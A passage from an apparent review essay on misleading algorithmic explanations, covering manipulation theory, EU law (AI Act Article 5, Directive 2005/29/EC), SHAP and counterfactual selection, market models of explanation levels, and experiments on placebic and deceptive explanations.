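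That paper answers a second comment from Franke. *Algorithmic Transparency, Manipulation, and Two Concepts of Liberty* (Franke, 2024) draws on Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, freedom from outside constraints, and positive liberty, living as one's "higher self" would. Franke thought that worries about manipulative transparency fit positive liberty, and that regulators who promote positive liberty are more likely to err because they must decide what people's better selves want. Klenk replied that revealing reasons means giving people good information and does not dictate what they should want. Telling someone that an algorithm's output determines her credit rating is accurate, but it gives her no reason to do anything if she doesn't know what a credit rating is.

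Klenk seems to be right in the case of refusal letters. A regulator can require the bank to mention the postcode without deciding whether the applicant should want a loan. Franke's warning would apply if the regulator judged letters by how wisely people behaved after reading them.

The greater difficulty is finding out the motives. Klenk admits that it is unclear whose motives count inside a company, and suggests that the purpose or function of an explanation might stand in for an intention. He also suggests looking at which methods were available and whether the company chose a more or less revealing one. Suppose the bank tested three letters and sent the one that drew the fewest complaints, even though another left applicants best informed. The test results would be strong evidence of its motives, but a bank that never tested its letters would have no such results to examine.

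When a language model writes the letter, perhaps nobody decided to leave out the postcode. Graff (2025) raises this problem for social media feeds in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*. Standard accounts of manipulation assume an intention or attitude that often can't be found there, so he would ask about risks to users' autonomy instead. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a Cardiff University blog post, still calls this manipulation but doesn't require intention. It treats the algorithm itself as the manipulator and holds that companies must take precautions before they release it. Either approach could cover a model that has learned to write letters people like. But since every explanation influences its reader somehow, both approaches need a way to identify which effects on people are objectionable.

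### Dark patterns and pitfalls

Researchers in interface design also separate intended from unintended harm. *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2019) describes dark patterns of explanation, which deceive users on purpose for someone else's benefit. One of them, "nebulous prioritization", closely resembles the bank's letter. A system with many inputs shows only a few, chosen by a vague notion of importance, which hides sensitive ones such as family status. The wording might be "based on factors such as", which is true whatever the list leaves out. Chromik and colleagues also imagine a bank that protects its reputation by having its system show the loan officer only reasons that no one could contest, so that the officer knows no more than the applicant.

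They concede that an explanation's form alone doesn't show whether it is a dark pattern. They also class an overwhelmingly long list of inputs as a dark pattern, but any shorter list may give a skewed picture of the model. An inspector who has only the letter therefore can't tell a deceptive selection from an honest attempt to be brief.

*Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) defines a pitfall as a harmful effect of an explanation that its designers neither intended nor foresaw. Its example comes from an experiment in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and lava to fetch food for trapped space explorers. The robots behaved identically and differed only in how they explained themselves. Two used ordinary language, and the third displayed Q-values, numbers that estimate how good each available action is. Nobody told the participants what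 the numbers were or which action each one belonged to.

The numbers still impressed both groups of participants. Those with a background in AI found this robot the least understandable but rated it as more intelligent because they associated mathematics with logical thinking. Those without that background thought the robot was intelligent because they couldn't understand it. The researchers had not expected either reaction.

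These are impressions of robots in videos, so they don't show that such numbers would lead anyone to make worse decisions. But they are a reason not to base a standard on intent alone. A bank could print unexplained SHAP values in its letters in good faith and still win the same undeserved respect. Ehsan and Riedl warn against treating the lack of intent as an excuse, and point out that anyone who knows of a pitfall can create it deliberately. An unintended effect can also become intentional over time. If a bank's own tests show that the numbers impress applicants without informing them, and the bank keeps sending the numbers, it is choosing that effect.

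### The ban on manipulation in the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in its guidance *Prohibited practices* that a system is banned only if it meets all of the article's conditions.

The prohibition applies only if someone places on the market, puts into service or uses an AI system that deploys the forbidden technique. This condition is easiest to meet when a language model writes the letter. If bank staff write a misleading letter about a model's score, the bank can argue that its staff misled the recipient and the AI system only calculated the score.

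The technique must be subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". A printed sentence about income is not subliminal. It is less clear whether a true but selective sentence can be deceptive. *Regulating AI* (Zhong et al., 2024) proposed definitions of all three kinds of technique, with examples from psychology and behavioural economics, but these definitions don't bind a court.

The technique must also have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. The letter may well do this, because the applicant can't sensibly decide whether to complain about a factor she has never heard of. The letter must also lead her to take a decision she would not otherwise have taken, which could include giving up a complaint. *Article 5*, Algolia's searchable copy of the provisionally agreed text, sets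 out this condition in full.

Finally, the practice must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Most letters like this one would probably not meet this condition, because a few months of unnecessary job-hunting is only a nuisance, though an applicant who loses a house over the refusal might have a case. Bundesnetzagentur's examples for this ban and the neighbouring one on exploiting vulnerable people are much more serious, including chatbots that promote self-harm and systems that target older people with scams.

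It is unclear how much intent the ban requires, and the Court of Justice will ultimately decide. "Purposefully" suggests that someone must mean to manipulate or deceive, while "objective or effect" suggests that results are enough. Under the Act's preamble, a company need not intend significant harm, but it is excused for distortions caused by outside factors that it could neither control nor reasonably foresee. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. Perhaps the best way to reconcile the wording is to require that the technique be purposeful, but not that its consequences be intended.

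A bank could also cite Recital 29, under which common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the applicable law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. But the recital would not help a bank whose letter breaches the duty to explain.

### Misleading commercial practices

Consumer law has a lower threshold. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* confirm that it still applies in full to AI systems, and give the example of social scoring by a trader, which may be unfair under Directive 2005/29/EC. That directive covers unfair practices by businesses towards consumers, including misleading ones.

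Under Article 6 of the directive, a practice can mislead even if the information is factually correct, when its overall presentation deceives or is likely to deceive the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Under Article 7, a trader misleads by omitting material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or by giving it in an unclear or ambiguous way. Under both articles, the practice must also cause, or be likely to cause, the average consumer to take a "transactional decision" that they would not have taken otherwise. No one has to suffer significant harm, and Article 11 requires member states to let courts or authorities stop a misleading practice without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence.

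These rules suit the bank's letter much better, because a true statement can still break them. But they apply only to practices that bear on a transactional decision, which means a decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for or keep a product, or whether to exercise a contractual right. Deciding not to act also counts. The rules easily cover Barocas and colleagues' imagined bank, which tells an applicant how to get an expensive loan but doesn't mention a cheaper one. But if the letter only discourages the applicant from complaining about her postcode, it probably falls outside the rules, because she has no contract with the bank and a complaint to a regulator is not a purchase. The bank could even argue that a bare refusal is not a commercial practice, because the directive requires a direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product.

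### What neither law reaches

Many misleading explanations fall below both thresholds. A placebic explanation can leave an applicant satisfied without changing what she buys or causing her significant harm, and so can unexplained numbers that merely make a system seem clever. Both laws require a changed decision, so neither covers an explanation that only wins unearned trust, even if that trust makes people less careful later.

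The directive also covers only traders' dealings with consumers. A loan officer or doctor who relies on a misleading explanation at work is not a consumer, and a public agency that refuses someone a benefit is not usually acting as a trader. The AI Act can cover both situations, and it counts harm to "another person", such as the doctor's patient. But its ban still requires a purposeful technique, so it probably does not apply if a provider's explanations make wrong diagnoses look right and nobody planned it. The provider's duties for high-risk systems would have to address that problem.

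### What a regulator could prove

The tests differ most in the evidence they need.

| Test | Is proof of intent needed? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's power account | Unclear | Long-term changes in how borrowers see the criteria |
| Franke's equilibrium test | No | Whether people change their minds when told the rest |
| Klenk's indifference view | Motive or purpose, but not malice | Rejected drafts, test results, reasons for the final choice |
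| Dark pattern | Yes | Internal documents, design history |
| Explainability pitfall | No | Tests on readers |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Probably for the technique, not for the harm | Design records, changed decisions, significant harm |
| Directive 2005/29/EC | No | The explanation, what it omits, its likely effect on a transaction |

A regulator could apply the directive, Franke's test and the idea of a pitfall without seeing any internal emails. For example, it could show one group the bank's letter and another group a letter that also mentions the postcode, then compare what they believe about the refusal and whether they would contest it. The AI Act would not normally prevent such a study. The European Commission says research into people's responses to deceptive AI stimuli is outside the Act, although this exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

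Applying Klenk's view or the dark-pattern label requires access to the company's records, which favours companies that keep none. Both are better suited to investigating a bank already under suspicion, or to setting a heavier penalty, than to checking ordinary letters. Wang's account is the hardest to enforce because the change it describes happens over years and across a whole society, so a regulator could hardly trace it to one bank.

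Every letter leaves something out, so a fuller one will nearly always change some readers' minds about something. To test letters by their effects, the regulator therefore has to decide beforehand which omissions matter. The directive's test is whether the average consumer needs the information for a transaction, but a refused applicant also needs whatever would help her contest the decision.

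## Theory: why providers can choose among explanations, and what they gain

One refusal can have many correct explanations, and they may name quite different reasons. A bank writing a refusal letter can therefore usually choose the explanation that suits it.

### Two main reasons for one refusal

SHAP, the feature attribution method that came first in Sovrano and colleagues' ranking, shows how this happens. It measures how far each of an applicant's inputs moves her score away from the average of a reference group. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the widely used version of the formula. The contribution of input *j* is

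Φ*ⱼ* = Σ [ |*J*|! (*d* − |*J*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*J* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*J*) ]

The sum runs over every set *J* of inputs that leaves out *j*, and *d* is the total number of inputs. The value *v*(*J*) is the average score obtained by keeping the applicant's values for the inputs in *J* and taking the others from people in the reference group. The last bracket is the change in that average when *j* is added to *J*. This change can depend on which inputs are already in the set, so the formula averages it over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. The fraction is the share of those orders in which exactly the inputs in *J* come before *j*.

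Suppose a bank gives one point for every £1,000 of income and five points for every year in the current job, and lends to anyone with at least 75 points. An applicant who earns £40,000 and has been in her job for two years scores 50. The bank could compare her with all its applicants, who average 90 points. Replacing every applicant's income with hers lowers that average to 80, and then replacing their time in the job with hers lowers it to 50. In the other order, the average falls from 90 to 60 and then to 50. Either way, income contributes −10 and time in the job −30.

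The bank could also compare her with the applicants who only just passed. In this example they earn more than the average applicant but have changed jobs more recently.

| | All applicants | Applicants who only just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | £50,000 | £60,000 |
| Average time in job | 8 years | 4 years |
| Average score | 90 | 80 |
| SHAP value of her income | −10 | −20 |
| SHAP value of her time in job | −30 | −10 |

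An honest bank could therefore tell her that her main problem was either her short time in the job or her income. The official commentary on US credit law accepts both comparisons. Comparing her with people who only just passed seems more useful to someone who wants a loan, but that is a judgement about what she needs and can't be derived from the model.

Counterfactuals give the bank even more choice. The applicant is 25 points short, so she would have got the loan with £25,000 more income, five more years in her job, or many combinations of the two, such as £10,000 more income and three more years.

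Bordt and colleagues show how much an explanation can depend on the reference group. They built a toy dataset with two groups, which could represent men and women, and explained the same decision twice. When they changed the reference group from the whole dataset to the person's own group, almost all of the attribution moved from one input to another. This matters for discrimination because a comparison among women alone can't show whether a woman's sex affected her score.

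### How much the methods disagree

The bank in this example uses a simple formula. With a more complex model, explanation methods can differ even on which inputs mattered. Bordt and colleagues trained a model to predict people's incomes and used four methods to explain its prediction for one person. One version of SHAP gave a lot of weight to the first of the 12 inputs, while DiCE, a counterfactual method that can also rank inputs, ranked the ninth highest. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person.

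*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) gives a similar example from Australian credit data. It lists the results of nine counterfactual algorithms, including variants, for one refused applicant. One algorithm found no answer. Of the other eight, one changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all 14 inputs, including sex. Goethals and colleagues conclude that a provider can get any input into the explanation by switching algorithms. That conclusion depends on the algorithm that changed every input, but the other seven together still changed ten.

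The choice of model also affects the explanation. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on a diabetes dataset, and the two agreed on 94% of predictions. But their SHAP explanations differed for a patient on whom they agreed. In another test, the SHAP values of a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. An explanation may therefore look reasonable even when the model has learned nothing.

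Bordt and colleagues' point is that these methods give different answers because they measure different things. Two explanations can therefore disagree without either being false. But the applicant normally gets only one, and she doesn't know what the others would have told her.

### When the provider chooses

Bordt and colleagues base their case against post-hoc explanations on the provider's freedom to choose among them. An explanation can help someone contest a decision or do better next time only if it is true. But a complex model has no single true reason for its output, only several defensible summaries. The provider chooses among these when it picks the explanation method, the settings, the model and the reference group. If its interests conflict with the applicant's, it will prefer an explanation that is hard to contest. The applicant can't easily show that it is the wrong one, because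 there is no correct one to compare it with.

They also doubt that a bank's explanations can earn trust the way a person's do. People come to trust someone whose explanations hold up over a long time and who would lose that trust by giving false ones. A refused applicant may deal with the bank only once, so the bank has much less to lose.

Bordt and colleagues don't think outside checks would help much. To check whether the explanations match the model, an examiner must be able to submit cases to the model. But then she can test it for discrimination directly and ignore the explanations. If she also sees the source code and the training data, she can rule out tampering, but she still has no grounds for calling a plausible reference group incorrect.

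This is convincing for a regulator, but less so for an applicant, who can't submit test cases. Even a partial explanation may give her a reason to complain, and without complaints the examiner may never investigate. Although there is no single true reason, a provider can't claim just anything. In the example above, every reference group would give the applicant's postcode a SHAP value of zero, because the score doesn't use it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that in adversarial contexts these explanations are "either trivial or harmful", which seems a little too strong.

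Goethals and colleagues describe how a provider could choose an explanation without changing the model or the data. It could switch to another type of explanation, though applicants might notice if their letters had different formats. Changing the settings of the same method would be less noticeable. Some methods also return several answers at once, or a new one on each run, so the provider can keep the one it prefers. The explanation remains technically correct in all these cases. Researchers have also shown that people can manipulate explanation methods so that a biased model looks harmless.

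It can be hard to tell a good choice of explanation from a bad one. In DiCE, for example, the provider can list the inputs that may appear in a counterfactual. A bank that wants to give useful advice would leave out age and sex, because applicants can't change them. But a bank that discriminates by sex would also leave them out, so its counterfactuals would never reveal the discrimination.

Goethals and colleagues group the possible motives into liability, beliefs and profit. A bank that favours one demographic group could tell other applicants that they needed twice the income. The maker of a self-driving car could choose the explanation of a crash that blames the other driver. Someone who wants stricter immigration rules could publicise the weight that a model predicting how well immigrants integrate gives to language skills, and leave out government support. For profit, a lender could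 steer applicants towards the loan that earns it most, as in Barocas and colleagues' example.

In one of their scenarios, an employer that would rather not hire older people uses a fair model but gives younger applicants easy, practical advice and tells older ones to change things they can't change. Over time, fewer older people succeed. An audit of the model's decisions would not find this discrimination, because it is in the explanations.

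These are scenarios, and Goethals and colleagues don't show that any company has deliberately acted this way. They cite research in which most developers chose between conflicting explanations by arbitrary rules, such as personal preference, so carelessness may currently be a bigger problem than strategic selection. An unhelpful explanation is no better for the applicant when it results from carelessness, but a careless provider should be easier to correct because it has no stake in which explanation it gives.

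### What an applicant can infer from one explanation

Two 2026 papers co-authored by Bordt identify a problem that comes from the complexity of the model and would remain even if every provider were honest.

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. An automated system refuses her a loan, and the bank suggests raising her balance to $14,000. This suggestion is a correct counterfactual, because the model would approve someone of the same age and income with $14,000 in the account. What else does she now know about the model?

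Possibly nothing, according to the theory in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. It starts from all the models that the applicant thinks the bank might be using. Once she knows her result, she can rule out every model that would have given her a different one. Call the remaining set *A*. The explanation lets her also rule out the models for which it would be false, which leaves a smaller set *B*. She then picks some other people at random, the sample *S*. Let *A*(*S*) be all the combinations of results that the models in *A* could give these people, and *B*(*S*) the combinations that the models in *B* could give them. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples,

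Pr[ *B*(*S*) ⊊ *A*(*S*) ] > 0

The symbol ⊊ means that *B*(*S*) is contained in *A*(*S*) and smaller than it, so there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a combination of results that was possible before. Even learning something about a tiny group of people very similar to her would be enough, provided the sample has some chance of including one of them.

A very simple model easily meets this standard. Suppose she knows that the bank uses a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant) with only one question. The model refuses her at $4,000 and would approve her at $14,000 with everything else the same, so the question must be about the balance, with a cut-off between the two amounts. She can conclude that the model approves everyone with $14,000 or more, whatever their age or income.

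If the tree can have any number of questions, it could approve a 32-year-old with exactly $50,000 and $14,000 and treat everyone else in any way. For any possible results in a random sample of other people, some tree produces those results and still makes the bank's letter true. The letter therefore rules out none of them, and Günther and colleagues call it uninformative.

They prove the same for SHAP when trees can have any depth. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for people who share at least one exact value with her. A deep enough tree can give everyone in the sample any score and adjust its scores elsewhere to keep her SHAP values the same. This holds even for models that add up a separate score for each input, where SHAP recovers each input's contribution exactly. Knowing exactly what an income of $50,000 contributes doesn't reveal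 what $51,000 would contribute if the score can change abruptly between the two.

Giving more explanations doesn't help, as long as their number is finite. A counterfactual does become informative if the bank guarantees that it is the nearest one, because the model must then refuse everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is. But the search methods in use look for a close counterfactual and can't guarantee that it is the nearest.

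A standard that required only faithfulness would not protect users either, because it would allow an "explanation" that merely repeats the model's output. Such an explanation is perfectly faithful but, according to the theory, uninformative.

The result doesn't show that the letter is worthless to real applicants as a hint. In the theory, an explanation counts as informative only if it rules something out for certain, even though banks don't use infinitely complicated models and most people would consider a tree that approves exactly one combination of age, income and savings very unlikely. Günther and colleagues leave versions based on probability to later work. The proof for SHAP also assumes inputs so finely measured that two people almost never share a value, which isn't true of a yes-or-no question on a form.

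It does show that the applicant is relying on an assumption that the model is fairly simple, which the letter doesn't say. The bank can check that assumption, but she can't.

### Three assumptions about a savings target

The applicant will probably act on the letter. In Günther and colleagues' example, she plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply with $14,000 at the age of 34. The model's answer doesn't guarantee that this new application will succeed, because it applied to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000, and her age and income will both have changed by then.

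Her plan involves up to three assumptions. Günther and colleagues show how these assumptions can fail with a complex model that uses different inputs, such as hours worked. The failures below are made-up examples that fit her figures.

**Monotonicity** means that increasing a favorable input never turns an approval into a refusal. If a balance of $14,000 is enough, $20,000 should be enough too, and a higher income shouldn't hurt. Formally, if the model *f* gives an applicant *x* at least *t*, the score needed for approval, it must still do so after any increase in that input. This fails if the model approves balances from $13,000 to $18,000 but refuses higher ones, perhaps because the few people in its training data with a larger balance and an ordinary income happened to default. An applicant who saved $20,000 after the bank suggested $14,000 would then be refused.

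**Stability of the counterfactual** means that the advice still works if her other circumstances change a little. Formally, there must be a range around each value of the counterfactual within which the model always approves. For her plan to work, these ranges must include an age of 34 and an income of $55,000. Suppose the model approves applicants over 33 only if they have $18,000. When she reapplies with $14,000, the bank refuses her again, even though its letter was true when she was sent it.

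Günther and colleagues found a similar case in real data. They trained a decision tree on German credit records, and it would approve one applicant if the applicant had savings of 100 Deutschmarks. But they could guarantee approval only as long as the applicant didn't open a checking account, which someone trying to look creditworthy might well do.

**Stability around the input** means that similar people would get similar advice. The applicant may assume that others in their early thirties, with about the same income and little in the bank, also need roughly $10,000 more. Formally, stability requires the model to refuse everyone within some range around her and approve all of them after the same change. But the model might accept a colleague aged 31 with $3,900, and refuse another even with $14,000. This wouldn't affect her own plan, but if she complained to a regulator that the bank demands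 $14,000 from people like her, the bank could show that this is false.

Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative, in the sense above, exactly when it has at least one of the two kinds of stability. The size of the range over which the advice stays valid also matters, because advice that holds only while her income changes by less than ten dollars is useless to her. They therefore want banks to state the range on an "explanation card" that comes with the letter. The stated range would still hold only while the bank kept the same model.

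Doctors can misread SHAP in a similar way. In another example from Günther and colleagues, a model predicts heart disease, and a doctor looks at a chart of the SHAP values for age among similar patients. The values rise with age, so the doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. But when the researchers raised one patient's age and left everything else alone, the predicted risk fell. A patient's score is the average score plus the SHAP values of *all* the inputs, and changing the age can also change the other inputs' SHAP values, which the chart didn't show.

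### Why competing firms may hold back

A provider can gain from choosing which explanation to give, and it may also gain from choosing how much to explain. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* that firms may stop short of full explanation even when customers who like explanations can go to a competitor that gives them, and that forcing firms to explain more can leave customers worse off.

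Their argument is a mathematical model of a market with two firms. An earlier version with the same title, Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), sets out the equations. Both firms sell a product that uses AI, such as loans. A customer's benefit from buying it is

*u* = *V* + *θq* − *p* − *t*(1 − *ξ*)|*x* − *e*|

*V* is the product's base value to the customer, *q* is its quality, *θ* is how much she cares about quality, and *p* is the price. The last term is her dissatisfaction with the explanation. Customers differ in the kind of explanation that suits them, *x*, and each firm has its own method, *e*. The further apart *x* and *e* are, the less the explanation helps her, and *t* measures how much she minds this mismatch. The level of explanation, *ξ*, runs from 0 for none to 1 for full. A firm that uses eight facts about each applicant might explain two of them at a low *ξ* and six at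 a high *ξ*. At the full level, the last term disappears because everyone gets an explanation that suits them.

The firms' methods are fixed from the start. Each firm decides how much to explain, then sets its quality *q*, and then its price *p*. Its profit is *pd* − *βq*², where *d* is its share of the customers and *β* determines how much quality costs. Explaining costs nothing, so cost gives firms no reason to explain less.

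They don't, because differences between their explanations protect them from price competition. If a customer finds one firm's explanations much more helpful than the other's, that firm can charge her a bit more without losing her. The more both firms explain, the less this difference matters. If the firms use different methods but offer the same quality and level of explanation *ξ*, each charges *t*(1 − *ξ*). With *t* at 100, they charge 100 if they explain nothing, 20 if they explain 80%, and 0 if they explain everything.

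In the 2022 version, unregulated firms with different methods would both settle on *ξ* = 1 − 1/(36*βt*) in a market where explanations matter more than quality. This level is always below 1 but can be close to it. It is 75% when *βt* is 1/9 and about 97% when *βt* is 1. Firms come closer to explaining everything as customers care more about explanations.

So far, a rule that requires full explanation appears to benefit customers, who would get better explanations at lower prices, so any harm must come from how the firms react. In the 2022 version, the rule can push both firms into losses until they leave the market and nobody gets the product. This step is hard to accept because quality costs *βq*², so a firm could avoid a loss by cutting its quality to zero instead of leaving. One firm could then sell a good, expensive product and the other a poor, cheap one, and under the paper's own results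 both firms make money in that kind of market.

The published version seems to rely more on quality. Davis reports in *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, a university news article, that firms can be encouraged to offer better products if one or both explain less than everything. The equations of the 2022 version suggest how. When the firms use different methods and only one explains, it wins customers from the other. Improving a product costs the same regardless of the number of customers, so it pays off more for the firm with more customers. Requiring both firms to explain everything removes this advantage. Customers lose if the drop in quality outweighs what they gain from better explanations and lower prices.

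The two versions judge policies by different goals and give different advice. The 2022 version considers total welfare, including firms' profits, and finds that a mandate is generally at least as good as an optional scheme if the regulator picks the right level. For example, when customers care a lot about explanations, an optional scheme leads one firm to explain everything and the other nothing, while the best mandate makes both explain a large part. When customers care little, the mandate adds nothing. The 2025 version considers only consumers' gains and finds that flexible rules do better than both full transparency and no regulation. Neither finding is a reason to oppose requiring explanations in general.

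These results depend on several assumptions, some of which fit credit badly. Every customer in the model buys from one of the two firms, so no applicants are refused. Customers can see the quality of the product before they buy, whereas real borrowers can hardly know how accurate a bank's model is. Explanations are always true, and customers only enjoy having them, as they would a better app. They never expose discrimination, help anyone contest a decision or win trust that the firm hasn't earned. The model therefore leaves out most of the reasons why laws require explanations.

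It is more relevant to products that people choose freely, such as insurance, which Davis gives as the paper's main example. Even there, the result depends on fuller explanations making firms more alike. If customers used the explanations to find out which insurer has the better model, more explanation could strengthen competition on quality. The 2022 version rules this out by assuming that customers already know the quality. The paper shows that a full mandate could harm consumers under certain conditions, but it contains no data on how often those conditions occur in actual markets.

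### Explanations as advertising space

Providers could also make money directly from explanations. Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, propose an "explanation platform" on which advertisers bid to place an advert next to an explanation. In their example, an applicant learns that she would have got a job interview if her CV had included the programming language Python, and she also sees an advert for a Python course.

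Counterfactuals suit advertising well because they identify something a person lacks when she has a strong reason to get it, and advertisers would pay for that knowledge. Greene and colleagues think the money could also do some good, because banks, employers and universities might then explain far more decisions than the law requires. Despite years of research, few companies offered explanations to consumers, and Greene and colleagues suspect this was because nobody had found a way to profit from them.

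But the provider would then have a price for each explanation. If 100 counterfactuals are available for one refusal, it could choose the one that attracts the highest bid, even if another would be easier or cheaper for the applicant to follow. It could also raise an explanation's market value by adding features the applicant doesn't need, which Greene and colleagues call a "spam explanation". An applicant who needed only Python might be told that she also needed a management certificate, and pay for two courses.

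A provider that earned money from every advert would earn a little from every refusal. The sums might be too small to affect a bank's lending, but an employer with thousands of applicants for each job loses nothing by rejecting most of them and could come to treat rejections as a source of income. Greene and colleagues call their own proposal a "double-edged sword" and ask whether it defeats the purpose of explaining decisions.

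## Experiments on trust and belief

A bank gains little from giving an empty or misleading explanation unless people accept it. Researchers test whether people do by showing them the same AI output with different explanations, or with none, and comparing what they say and believe afterwards. Most of these experiments use online volunteers and simulated systems, so they can show that an explanation changes attitudes, but not how often this happens to real loan applicants.

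### Explanations that carry no information

In Ellen Langer's best-known experiment, a researcher at a library copying machine asked people to let her go first. When she gave no reason, 60% agreed. When she said she was in a rush, 94% agreed, and when she said "because I have to make copies", 93% did. These figures are for a small favour, letting her copy five pages.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea on software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, such as a note that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read how the app used those details to calculate calories and nutrients, and how certain each recommendation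 was.

Only two of the ten people given no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the group given placebic explanations and all ten in the group given real ones. When the app recommended salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

Each group had only ten people, and Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests. Even if placebic explanations had no effect on what people chose, a split as uneven as four against none would occur in about 9% of such experiments. All the participants were German and had a background in IT. The study justifies further research but is weak evidence on its own.

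In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught people two chess tactics, the fork (attacking two pieces at once) and the pin (trapping a piece in front of a more valuable one). During practice, an AI assistant recommended a move whenever someone made a mistake. One group saw only the move. Another also read placebic comments such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third also read informative ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

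Everyone then solved puzzles without help, earning higher scores for using fewer moves and less time. The informed group averaged 0.129, the group without explanations 0.110, and the placebic group 0.102. The difference between the informed and placebic groups was significant. Yet among the 96 people who answered the final survey, satisfaction with the assistant was about the same in all three groups, and the informed group did not rate its explanations as significantly more helpful than the placebic group did.

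Shymanski and colleagues set out to show that almost any explanation satisfies people more than none, and they say in their abstract that they did. Their data don't support this, because people without explanations were just as satisfied. This may be because the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, which could have annoyed people. The groups of about 30 were also too small to rule out a moderate difference. The test scores need some caution too, since the analysis dropped 163 of 371 puzzle attempts for being unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes.

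The pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues had about twice as many people per group and is firmer evidence. They tested whether the ratings were close enough to count as equal, defined as within half a point on a seven-point scale. Ratings of satisfaction with the AI agent only just passed this test (*p* = 0.048). Ratings of how much the explanations had helped neither differed significantly nor passed as equal, so that result is unclear. Again, people with placebic explanations were not significantly more satisfied with their practice than people with none.

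These two studies support a narrower claim than the usual one, which is that people don't reliably rate useful explanations above empty ones. It isn't clear that people prefer an empty explanation to none. Eiband and colleagues did find that preference, but they asked about trust and had ten people per group.

Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people who believe they can look up an explanation of an algorithm may feel that they understand it, even if they never read the explanation. The researchers think this happens because having access makes people feel empowered. The false sense of understanding can lead people to rely on the algorithm without good reason. The strength of the effect depends partly on whether people expect the explanation to help them use the algorithm better.

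If the finding carries over to credit, a notice telling refused applicants that they can request reasons could by itself make some of them feel informed. It may not carry over fully, because Ostinelli and colleagues studied consumers following an algorithm's recommendations, and someone who has just been refused a loan has a stronger motive to read the reasons.

### Arguments for wrong answers

An explanation can also argue for something false. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports 11,780 observations from 589 American participants. They rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict on each, and could then revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. The verdict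 was sometimes wrong, and the explanation then argued for the wrong answer.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation misled people further, but by less than half as much as the verdict alone, raising belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowering belief in the true ones by another 0.72.

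Participants believed a false headline 0.35 points less when its explanation didn't logically support the verdict than when it did, which is about as much as explanations had added. But for true headlines, bad logic made no significant difference. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading an explanation for it.

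The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that deceptive explanations change beliefs more often than honest ones. Ratings did move further after deceptive explanations, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues did not include this comparison in the plan they registered in advance, and the result may have a less alarming explanation. Someone who already rates a true headline as probably true can raise that rating only a little when an honest explanation confirms it, but can lower it a lot when a deceptive one contradicts it. Ratings could therefore move further after deceptive explanations even if both kinds were equally persuasive.

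The study also used only 28 headlines, and its explanations were arguments about the news, not accounts of how the system reached its verdict. It is more relevant to a chatbot that defends a wrong answer than to a bank's letter explaining a decision.

Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, came closer to the bank's case, because their explanations were presented as the system's reasons. They asked 162 people to predict whether a patient had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day and whether water was safe to drink. After making a prediction, each person saw the system's and could switch to it. Half also saw an explanation that related the case to similar ones in the records. The information in these explanations was accurate, but it played no part in the system's predictions, which were random guesses and right half the time.

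Among people who initially disagreed with the system, those who saw an explanation were more likely to switch (odds ratio 2.18). If 30% would switch without an explanation, for example, about 48% would switch with one. The explanations also made people more confident in their final answers (odds ratio 2.06), more likely to say they trusted the system (2.68), and more willing to let it do the rest of the work alone (1.98).

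These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for switching runs from 1.04 to 4.56, so the true effect could be very small or very large. Sadeghi and colleagues recruited people through their professional networks and a faculty newsletter, and 91 of the 261 who started did not finish. No group received faithful explanations, so the study can't show whether misleading explanations were more persuasive than faithful ones would have been. It does show that adding explanations can increase people's trust in AI output that is no better than chance.

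### Equal trust in right and wrong answers

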